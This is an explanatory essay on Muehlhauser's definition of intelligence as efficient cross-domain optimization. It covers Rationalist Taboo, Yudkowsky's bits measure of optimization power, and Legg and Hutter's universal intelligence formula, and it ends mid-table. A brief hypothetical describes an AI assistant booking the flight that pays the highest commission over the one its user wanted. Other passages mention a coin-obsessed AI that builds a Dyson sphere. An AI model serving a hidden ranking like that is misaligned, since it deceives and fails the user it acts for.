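# Replacing the Word "Intelligence": Muehlhauser's Definition as Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization

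## The chapter and the technique of banning a word

"Efficient cross-domain optimization" is a definition of intelligence from writers concerned with the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It means the ability to achieve goals in many environments, relative to the resources used. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the phrase in a blog post in October 2008. Luke Muehlhauser used it three years later in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a short chapter dated 15 December 2011. The chapter proposes that people who disagree about what intelligence is should stop using the word and say what they mean by it. Muehlhauser said he meant efficient cross-domain optimization.

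The chapter belongs to a series that Muehlhauser first published as a website, Facing the Singularity. MIRI, which he directed for a time, released the series as an e-book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), and let readers choose what to pay, including nothing. The chapter is the seventh of fifteen. It follows six on Muehlhauser's own history and rational thinking, and comes before others such as "Plenty of Room Above Us" and "The AI Problem, with Solutions". Readers need the definition early because the book's thesis is that machines will surpass human levels of intelligence and ability this century, and they cannot judge that without knowing what the machines are supposed to surpass us in.

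Muehlhauser opens with an anecdote in which Yudkowsky loses patience with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier over whether a machine can be intelligent. Muehlhauser blames much of the confusion about AI on disagreements about what "intelligent" means. He illustrates this with the old puzzle about a tree that falls unheard, and recommends banning the word. To replace it, he starts with the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and divides that ability by the resources an agent uses. He ends by telling readers that their own definition no longer matters, and goes back to using "intelligence" for convenience.

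### Rationalist Taboo

The falling tree comes from Yudkowsky's essays on words. Albert says the tree makes a sound whether or not anyone is there, because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air. Barry says nothing can be a sound if no one hears it, because he means an experience in someone's head. If the two men are asked separately about vibrations and about experiences, they give the same answers. Their dispute is verbal, meaning that it disappears once both sides say what they mean by a word.

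Yudkowsky's remedy borrows from Taboo, a party game in which a player must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of the related words on a card. For "baseball", the card might rule out "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base". Rationalist Taboo bans a disputed word and its synonyms from a discussion, so each speaker must say what they mean by it. It is harder than the game. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008), Yudkowsky describes baseball as an artificial conflict between groups, in which people use a long wooden cylinder to strike a thrown spheroid and then run between four safe positions. He describes a bat similarly, as a tapering rod narrow enough at one end for a human to grasp and swing.

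A player of the party game can win by using a synonym that isn't on the card. Yudkowsky forbids synonyms, and he also forbids inventing a new short phrase to replace the old word. He compares this to programming, where a pointer holds the address of stored data. The task is to "dereference the pointer, not allocate a new pointer", which means going to the address and reading the data there.

A person can do the exercise alone. A student who goes to "school" to get an "education" may notice, without those two words, that they spend their days sitting beside bored teenagers and listening to familiar material. The exercise can also reveal a disagreement hidden by the use of a shared word. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of any group of futurists would agree that AI was thirty years away, but that they might well disagree if they had to describe what they expected to see without using the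 term "AI".

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) describes a closely related technique, the method of elimination. When two parties disagree about whether a sentence is true, they stop using the word that may be causing the trouble. They then look for a sentence without that word that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute, meaning that if reasonable people agreed on whether the new sentence was true, they would also agree on the original one. The dispute was about more than the word if they find such a sentence, and was probably verbal if they don't. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet tend to have little left to argue about once they stop using "planet", but people who argue over free will may find that they still disagree about moral responsibility.

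Chalmers is more relaxed than Yudkowsky about new labels. When two people define freedom differently, he lets them use "freedom₁" and "freedom₂" and asks what they still disagree about. Yudkowsky would call these newly allocated pointers, but they seem harmless, since a subscript has no associations from ordinary speech. Chalmers also recognizes a limit to the method. Some words are so basic that banning them and their cognates leaves no words for stating a real disagreement. He calls such disputes "bedrock", and his candidates include disputes over what people ought to do and which creatures are conscious.

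### Lanier and the Dyson sphere

Muehlhauser never applies the technique to his opening anecdote, so it makes a good test. As Yudkowsky remembers their panel, Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine, and that calling it intelligent was "bad poetry, or something along those lines". Yudkowsky asked whether Lanier would still deny that a computer program was intelligent if it repeatedly rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and built a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy. Muehlhauser does not record an answer, and the account of Lanier's view comes from Yudkowsky, his opponent, who admits that it is loose.

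If Yudkowsky and Lanier could not use "intelligent", "smart", "clever" or "thinking", Yudkowsky could still make nearly the same claim, that a computer program could redesign itself, invent and build new machinery, travel to another star and enclose it. Lanier's position would be harder to restate, because "just a machine" could mean quite different things.

Perhaps Lanier meant that no program could ever do such things. If so, the two men disagree about what is possible, and their disagreement has little to do with the word "intelligence". But being a machine does not obviously limit a program's performance, and the remark about poetry suggests that Lanier meant something else.

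He could instead have meant that a program might do all this without experiencing or understanding anything. Yudkowsky's question does not address that claim, because a Dyson sphere is evidence of engineering. Whether any disagreement remains depends on what Yudkowsky believes about the program's inner life. If they differ on that, banning more words will not help them much, because on Chalmers's account they have probably reached a bedrock disagreement.

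Taken literally, "bad poetry" suggests a different objection, that people should not use a word for machines that belongs to persons. Nothing a machine built at Alpha Centauri would settle whether that is right. Chalmers, borrowing a phrase from Charles Peirce, places such claims under "the ethics of terminology". He regards them as substantive because a term's accepted meaning affects which questions people ask and which inferences they naturally draw.

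A video conversation between Lanier and Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2008 offers a little evidence about which claim mattered to Lanier. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog notice of the conversation, lists among its topics whether machines can be people, the point of trying to explain consciousness, and Lanier's attack on the modern IQ test. These topics suggest a concern with minds and persons more than a forecast about what programs will never be able to do, although a list of topics from a different occasion proves little.

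Yudkowsky's retort also breaks his own rule. It ends on the disputed word, and it persuades only listeners who already feel that anything able to build a Dyson sphere deserves to be called intelligent. Without the word, he would have had to ask whether a program could build one, which is the question that matters to someone worried about what machines may do. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm agree in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They say that the kind of machine they fear need not be sentient or understand anything, as long as it is very capable of achieving its goals, and Lanier could have accepted this while keeping his objection.

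### How the old word gets back in

Muehlhauser applies the ban more loosely than Yudkowsky does. He suggests that people who find they mean different things by "intelligence" talk about "analytic ability" or "problem-solving ability" instead. By Yudkowsky's standard, these phrases are as unclear as the word they replace. People who disagreed about whether a calculator or a beaver is intelligent will probably disagree, along the same lines, about whether it has problem-solving ability. Muehlhauser claims only that the swap brings them "closer to arguing about facts", which is fair, but his own phrase is open to the same complaint. "Efficient cross-domain optimization" improves on "intelligence" only as far as he can specify what counts as optimizing, which environments matter, and what resources the agent used. Yudkowsky specifies the first by measuring optimization in bits, according to how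 few of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good.

Muehlhauser's definition of intelligence is a ratio, and he gives no units for either part of it. Nobody can refute a stipulated meaning, since he may use words as he likes, but a stipulation can still fail to pick out one quantity. Suppose an engineer similarly defines "sturdiness" as the load a bridge bears divided by the material in it. Unless the engineer also says where on the bridge the load sits and whether to measure material by weight or by cost, two colleagues can follow the definition exactly and rank the same two bridges in opposite order.

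Muehlhauser grants that his definition may not match what some readers mean by intelligence, but says "it doesn't matter", because he has banned the word and nothing he goes on to say about AI will depend on their meaning. This is a sound rule for reading him, but it doesn't fit well with how he arrived at the definition. He looked for what people commonly have in mind when they define intelligence, and he included resources because few of us would say he had become more intelligent if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars. If he had really given up the word, he would have no reason to mind a definition that implied he had. The two can be reconciled if, as Chalmers holds, ordinary usage can lead an inquirer to a useful concept, provided that the inquirer then justifies claims about it on other grounds. On that view, the Gates example explains where Muehlhauser found his concept but does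 not show that the concept is useful.

Muehlhauser then goes back to using "intelligence" because it is shorter, and asks readers to substitute the long phrase each time. A careful reader can do that for a page or two, but over a whole book the word's ordinary associations are likely to come back. Muehlhauser and Helm give reasons to expect those associations to be favorable. They cite psychological research in which laypeople link intelligence with being creative, socially competent and careful, and see it as the opposite of being dishonest or unreliable. The associations differ between cultures (Chinese concepts of intelligence tend to include modesty and perseverance), but people overwhelmingly associate the word with good traits. Because they feel warmly about intelligence, they infer that whoever has more of it also has more of the other virtues.

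Muehlhauser and Helm find an AI researcher, J. Storrs Hall, doing this. Hall suggested that machines may turn out to be more moral than people, citing as partial evidence the strong negative correlation between criminality and IQ in humans. Without the shared word "intelligence", his argument is that people who score higher on IQ tests commit fewer crimes, so a machine that is good at achieving its goals in many environments will behave better than we do. Put this way, the conclusion no longer follows from the premise. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that the correlation may depend on human brains and human societies, which the machine doesn't have.

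The same check applies to arguments that Muehlhauser's allies might like better. Anyone who infers the powers of a future machine from what high-IQ people achieve has also switched from one sense of "intelligence" to another, and needs to give a reason for thinking that the human pattern carries over. In such cases, Chalmers advises stating the linking premise openly and, ideally, putting the conclusion without the disputed word. Evidence about IQ may bear on efficient cross-domain optimization, but somebody has to argue for the connection, and Muehlhauser's shorthand makes that easy to forget.

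### Other replacements for the word

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm were stricter about avoiding the word than Muehlhauser had been a few months before. They replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" throughout their paper. They observe that if such a machine's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, its power to do so gives no reason to expect that it will be honest or ever decide it has made enough. "Superoptimizer" is a new label too, but unlike "intelligence", it has no historical association with IQ testing and school prizes.

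Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept the word in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but defined it differently. They define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, a short definition that doesn't mention resources. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine, which physicists identify by what it does. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. They argue that prediction can be scored more or less objectively, by the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. Steering also involves a free choice of destination, so two equally skilled minds may steer to opposite places. The instruction to readers has hardly changed since 2011. "Words are just words", they write, and they ask readers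 who meet the term "artificial intelligence" to think of artificial prediction and steering rather than book smarts or consciousness.

A review in the magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The reviewer objects that if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, whereas an economist can understand markets without directing them. Stipulating a definition is not enough to answer this. The objection would succeed if Yudkowsky and Soares showed only that some machine predicts superbly, called it intelligent for that reason, and concluded that it must steer. But they also argue that predicting the physical world well can require designing experiments, and an experimenter who finds halfway through that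 the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change plans, which is steering. The reviewer answers that this shows only that systems without goals cannot make certain predictions. Banning the word "intelligence" here still leaves a substantive question about how well a system can predict if it pursues no goals of its own.

The post *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"* bans the word "intelligence". It appeared after the 2025 book on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky created, and its author, who goes by Ray, proposes the title phrase as a name for what is frightening about superintelligence. Relentlessness is the ability to keep trying after failing. Resourcefulness is the ability to find many resources and use them in nonstandard ways. Creativity is the ability to see a situation so differently that whole new classes of approach appear. Ray wants to separate these traits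 from other mental work. A system might do difficult cognitive tasks by knowing a great deal and matching patterns, and researchers could then try to get useful labour from AI without the relentlessness.

When a commenter pointed out that MIRI's old definition, cross-domain optimization, already covered all this, Ray agreed and claimed only to describe some of its inner workings more clearly. Others thought the list left out discernment, the ability to tell which of many attempts deserves more effort. Ray had admitted from the start that the phrase was a mouthful. One reader predicted that nobody would ever say it and suggested "superagency" instead.

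## Optimization power: how small a target was hit

Yudkowsky proposed a unit for optimization in *Optimization* (2008), a blog post he wrote because he expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence". He returned to it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Muehlhauser later used "optimization power" more loosely, for the ability that he divides by resources.

### Counting outcomes

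To score an optimizer, list every possible outcome and rank them all from worst to best by the optimizer's preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction is the optimization power in bits:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

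Suppose a driver can take any of eight routes home and prefers the faster ones. If she takes the second fastest, a quarter of the routes (two of the eight) are at least as good, so she scores 2 bits. The fastest route would score 3 bits, the fourth fastest 1 bit and the slowest 0. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. If an optimizer scores 20 bits, only one in 1,048,576 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it achieved, which Yudkowsky rounds to one in a million.

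Because the score is a logarithm, scores on separate tasks add up. If the driver also finds the best of eight parking spaces, worth 3 bits, then 2 of the 64 combinations of route and space are at least as good as hers on both counts, and her total is 5 bits. But a machine that solves the same puzzle twice also scores twice as much, although it is no more capable. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using the expected score from a single run.

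Yudkowsky's main example is a Toyota Corolla, which he takes to contain roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle, and most of those that made a working car would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, would nearly always leave the car without air conditioning. Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimized but not optimal, because some arrangements would be faster, safer and more economical. Those better arrangements make little difference to its score. Even if a billion times as many arrangements were at least as good as the Corolla, it would lose only 30 bits from a very large total.

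Audiences sometimes tell him that creationists argue this way, from the improbability of shaking a box of atoms and getting a rabbit. He agrees that this is improbable, but creationists overlook natural selection, which has kept and built on useful accidents for billions of years. A high score suggests that something other than chance was at work, and that could be natural selection or an engineer.

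However, an improbable result is not always evidence of an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would have scored at least 100 bits. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, a score of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimizer was there, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### The baseline and the ranking

The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline measure, which gives the weight each outcome would have if nothing were optimizing. The driver's eight routes had equal weights, so counting them was enough. When the weights differ, one adds up the weights of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that restates Yudkowsky's idea, treats the weights as default probabilities, so 2 bits means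 there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well without optimization.

A commenter on that post observes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If a person wandering aimlessly would come by a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, getting one counts as 2 bits of optimization in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But somebody has to supply these probabilities, and the commenter thinks that is basically the entire problem. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) had already criticized the usual definition for not explaining what "a million random tries" would be.

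The essay *Meaning and Agency*, which a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), uses another of Yudkowsky's examples to explain the difficulty. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score your friend's driving, you compare it with a baseline in which the car turns at random at every junction. This requires forgetting that your friend is a competent driver while remembering everything else about the city. To do this in general, you would already have to know which part of the world was the optimizer. The essay concludes that the measure is more useful for checking a suspected agent than for finding one. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) instead compares an agent with a reference agent, which may do nothing. This removes the need to forget anything, but the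 score then depends on the choice of reference agent.

The score also depends on which preferences we attribute to the optimizer. Thirty coin flips produce a jumble of heads and tails, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that, without some limit on which preferences are plausible, we could explain any behavior as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky's limit is that a goal is worth positing only if it shortens the description of what we observe. Describing the sequence the mind wanted takes as long as reporting the flips, so positing that goal shortens nothing. Similarly, if a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. Positing a goal is useful for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because an observer who supposes that it is trying to win can predict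 that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

An observer who does not know what an optimizer wants can use some of the evidence to infer its preferences, some to infer its power, and the rest to check both guesses. Partial knowledge of its preferences may be enough. Anyone who found alien cables made of a flexible, high-temperature superconductor could see that they were an excellent way to carry electricity, even without knowing what the aliens wanted it for. The method fails if the process has no consistent ranking of outcomes. In evolution, one variant of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky says that we cannot interpret a process that goes round such a cycle as optimizing.

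The Corolla example raises the question of whose ranking to use. Yudkowsky defines the score by the preferences of the optimizing process, yet he ranks the car by a human user's preferences. This isn't a problem for a car, which has no preferences. But an AI assistant acting for a user may follow a different ranking from hers. Suppose she asks for the best of 1,024 flights, and the assistant books the one with the highest commission, which she would rank 512th. The assistant has scored 1 bit by her ranking and 10 bits by the ranking of whoever collects the commission. The 1-bit score measures how well the assistant served her, but the 10-bit score may better predict what it will do next. To apply Yudkowsky's test, she should ask which ranking predicts the assistant's choices, whatever instructions she gave it.

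### Easy targets with high scores

Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Muehlhauser later borrowed, made the main objection in the comments on *Optimization*. He wrote that the size of a target does not show how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the space is rough or misleading.

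A padlock has four dials of ten digits each and gives no hint until all four are right. Opening it means finding one combination in 10,000, which counts as 13.3 bits and takes about 5,000 tries on average. A second padlock has a hundred such dials, but each one clicks when it reaches the right digit. Opening it counts as 332 bits, yet someone who can hear the clicks has to move the dials at most 900 places in total.

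Phil Goetz gave a mathematical version in the same thread. The task is to maximize the negative of a point's distance from the origin, so the answer is always the origin. If each coordinate can take 1,024 values, finding the origin is worth 20 bits in two dimensions and 1,000 bits in a hundred, yet a program that prints only zeros will find it every time. Another commenter hoped to express hard and easy search spaces in common terms so that their targets could be compared. Legg replied that listing the options in order of desirability makes any hard problem easy, but that making the list requires solving the problem first.

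Under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Toby thought that songs would be millions of times more common than solutions to the first task, so a song would score lower, even though composing one is much harder than printing zeros with a few lines of code. But a factor of a million lowers the score by only about 20 bits, so by Toby's estimate the two tasks would score almost the same.

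Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy to Toby because he sees the answer at once. A mind that missed the pattern might have to struggle over every bit, and the same mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. For someone who could only submit random strings and hear whether they passed, the first task would be the harder one. (Yudkowsky calls it the "alternating-bits" problem, which reverses the rule, but two strings would qualify either way.)

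This reply draws on a distinction Yudkowsky had made in his exchange with Legg. A problem's difficulty is the mental effort it seems to need, which depends on who is looking at it. Optimization power is how far the result was from what would have happened anyway. Intelligence is how efficiently the optimizer used its resources to get that result. For example, a person who loses their limbs has less power to shape the world but is no less intelligent.

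Effort can also mislead us about where the optimizing happens. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to optimize in every game. Yudkowsky would compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with something like natural selection. If a much cleverer programmer could have written Deep Blue as easily as we compute a list of Fibonacci numbers, the program would have played just as well.

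This answers the complaint that the measure does not track difficulty, but Legg had another objection. Yudkowsky had introduced his bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", so something with a very high score should be a powerful mind. But on problems like Goetz's, a very simple program on modest hardware would get an enormous score, and nobody would call that program a powerful mind. Yudkowsky did not reply to this objection in the thread.

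Legg was right that scores from different problems cannot be used to compare minds, because whoever sets the problem can make the score as large as they like by enlarging the space. Physical things raise the same problem. When LessWrong reran *Optimization*, a reader asked how the measure would compare the engineers who designed the Corolla with the oil refinery that produced its fuel. If one counts arrangements of molecules, the refinery may well score higher. By the time of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky was telling commenters that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

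The bits are more useful for comparing optimizers that face the same task with the same baseline, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did. A commenter named David wanted to average the scores over a class of landscapes. A program that can only walk uphill would then score lower than one that can find the highest peak in a mountain range, even though the two would score the same on a single hill. Legg and Hutter's score covers many environments for a similar reason.

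Scores can also be too low. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is to prevent a certain coin from landing heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power a search of the universe in case somebody has tricked it and the coin still exists. About half the baseline outcomes would have met this goal anyway, so the AI can never score much above one bit.

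Yudkowsky also describes a version of the measure that might answer this. It counts plans instead of outcomes and ranks them by how well they can be expected to turn out. Very few plans make heads as unlikely as this one does, so the AI might score highly, but somebody would have to decide how to weight each possible plan.

The coin matters because Yudkowsky wanted the concept for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He says the notion of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for that discussion, but the number of bits scored on one task is neither. A program that prints 10 million zeros scores many bits and is harmless, while the AI with the coin scores one bit and is taking a star apart, or at least surrounding it. Correctly setting a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, one of Yudkowsky's own examples, is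 also worth one bit.

### Attempts at a better formula

Alex Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) recommends talking about optimization processes as a way to "taboo" the word "intelligence", and then tries to make Yudkowsky's measure precise. Altair tentatively proposes dividing the rate at which expected utility is rising by the size of the expected utility. Utilities are numbers that represent how strongly an optimizer prefers each outcome.

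Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius, have no natural zero, which is a problem for Altair's score. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% increase, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, is only a 36% increase. Adding a constant to every utility likewise changes the score, even though the optimizer's preferences stay the same.

There is a good reason to want utilities, however. Most optimizers choose between plans without knowing exactly how each will turn out. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends Yudkowsky's formula to plans by averaging the scores of a plan's possible outcomes. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, gives a case in which this goes wrong. Three outcomes are equally likely by default, and the optimizer values them at 0, 3 and 4. A plan that is certain to produce the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes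 scores higher, at 0.79 bits on average, even though the optimizer prefers the safe plan, which has an expected utility of 3 compared with the gamble's 2.

The first of the two posts proposes a repair that replaces the share of outcomes with a share of utility. The score is based on the fraction of the default expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with every utility measured from the worst outcome. With the same three outcomes, reaching the best one would score 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what Yudkowsky's formula would have given. The post rejects the repair because of this sensitivity, but it says the effect makes the score arbitrarily low, which does not follow from its formula.

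*Optimisation Measures* then examined whether any formula could do better, and listed six conditions it should meet. The score should vary smoothly with its inputs. It should not change if someone multiplies every utility by the same positive number, or adds the same constant to each. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same, and higher for a plan with higher expected utility. The score for tossing a coin between two plans should be the average of their scores.

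The post proves that any measure meeting all six conditions is just expected utility on some choice of scale, with its zero at the default. This result is weaker than the impossibility suggested by the post's full title, since expected utility does meet the conditions. Only a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird" rules it out.

Yudkowsky's formula fails three of the six conditions. Its score can jump when a small change in utility moves one outcome past another, it can rate the worse plan higher, and it gives a positive score for doing nothing. The driver with eight routes scores 1.09 bits on average if she picks one at random, which is more than the AI with the coin can score.

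Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same post, drops the condition about tossing a coin between plans. It measures how much a plan changes the default probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A plan's score is the smallest change that would have done at least as well, so any change beyond that does not raise the score.

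Garrabrant's formula handles the coin example better. An AI that cut the chance of heads from a half to one in a million would score about 9 bits, and would gain about half a bit more each time it halved the remaining chance. Building the Dyson sphere would raise its score only if that made heads even less likely.

Legg's objection applies to all of these formulas, because they score a result without regard to how hard it was to find. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point with an example of two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by the standards of whoever presses it, and the other delivers a taco. On Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimization power, though both are equally easy to press.

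## Cross-domain: success in many environments

Success at one task does not show how widely an optimizer's skill extends. For the cross-domain part of his definition, Muehlhauser relied on a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which lists 71 definitions, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three common features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into the sentence Muehlhauser quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

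Some of the 71 definitions fit Legg and Hutter's sentence badly. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Edwin Boring said it was whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter answer that abilities such as learning and understanding are implicit in their sentence, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. They also concede that no definition is objectively the correct one. This is only a small problem for Muehlhauser, because he has banned the word "intelligence" and needs only a useful concept.

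Muehlhauser illustrates breadth with an example from Yudkowsky. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. That takes more than a long list of skills, because a robot with one program for hives and another for dams would match both animals but would not design the honeycomb dam.

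His other example is Watson, the IBM computer that could beat people at the quiz show Jeopardy! but would be helpless if dropped in a lake or left to find its own electricity. This is a weaker example, because it tests Watson's body as well as its intelligence. A paralyzed engineer would also sink, but that wouldn't make the engineer less intelligent. A fairer test would be to describe the lake to Watson and ask for a plan, though the Watson of 2011 would probably have failed that too.

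### The formal score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the agent's next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

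The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. If the shortest program is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves it. Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They favor simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well.

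To show that the score gives sensible results, they compare some simple agents. One acts at random. Another keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. A third remembers two turns instead of one, and a fourth also looks two turns ahead. In one environment, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing at first, but on the next turn the agent slides down and gets a larger reward. Only the fourth agent would find that climbing is worthwhile.

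Legg and Hutter argue that the scores rise in that order, and that even the simple table-keeper would outscore Deep Blue, which scores almost nothing outside chess. The formula also avoids the problem Legg raised about bits, that a trivial program can earn an enormous score on an easy problem, because a program that prints only zeros scores only in environments that reward zeros.

But nobody can calculate the score. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also uncomputable. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to that of a random sequence, which has no pattern of any kind, even though practical tests can check for only some patterns.

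Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces any particular short program more often than any particular long one, so the sampling itself applies the weights. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran the others twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. An agent's average reward is its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

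When six agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, they ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly. The expected ranking only modestly supports the test, since the researchers were checking it against what they already believed about a few simple programs. They acknowledge that no experiment could confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

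### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine that works like Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments with a list structure would have short programs on that machine, so they would count for more. Switching machines changes each K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant matters here because K is in an exponent, though mathematicians can often ignore such constants elsewhere. A change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

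Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of weights can distort an agent's score. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum, or to "hell", where it is always zero. They give this environment 0.999 of the total weight and leave 0.001 for all the others. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. If the right action is to do nothing, an agent that never does anything gets a nearly perfect score.

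They prove that for any computable agent, a reference machine can be chosen that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A reference machine can also be chosen that puts the score of AIXI, built for a different machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes a related result he published in 2009, that for any environment there is a reference machine on which that environment almost entirely determines every agent's score.

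The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that limiting the machine's complexity would help, and they expected highly intelligent agents to score about the same whichever simple machine was used. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but point out that nobody knows which machine is natural. One proposal is to require short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), published some months before Leike and Hutter's paper, proposes using the universe itself. It also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who devised this way of assigning probabilities, wanted the choice to be subjective, because a machine with no prior information built in was no use to him.

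Legg and Hutter returned to the question in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-authored. The report concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, it suggests collecting as much data as possible from sources that interest us and training a predictor on it, which in effect lets the data determine the weights. It also says that its own use of the score is "not literal".

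Leike and Hutter's result shows that the formula cannot exclude silly machines, so a person has to exclude them. It does not show that two sensible machines would rank agents differently, and there is little evidence on whether they would. Legg and Veness got similar rankings when they made small changes to BF, but they did not try a second language.

### Two quantities called "optimization power"

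Muehlhauser uses the term "optimization power" for Legg and Hutter's ability to achieve goals in many environments, but Yudkowsky uses it for a different quantity. Legg and Hutter add up rewards, while Yudkowsky counts bits, and the two measures can rank the same agents in opposite order.

Suppose there are two equally weighted environments with 1,024 possible outcomes each. In both, one outcome is worth 1.00, 511 are worth 0.99, and the other 512 are worth nothing. Agent X gets the best outcome in the first environment and a worthless one in the second. Agent Y gets an outcome worth 0.99 in both.

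| | First environment | Second environment | Average bits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 10 bits, reward 1.00 | 0 bits, reward 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
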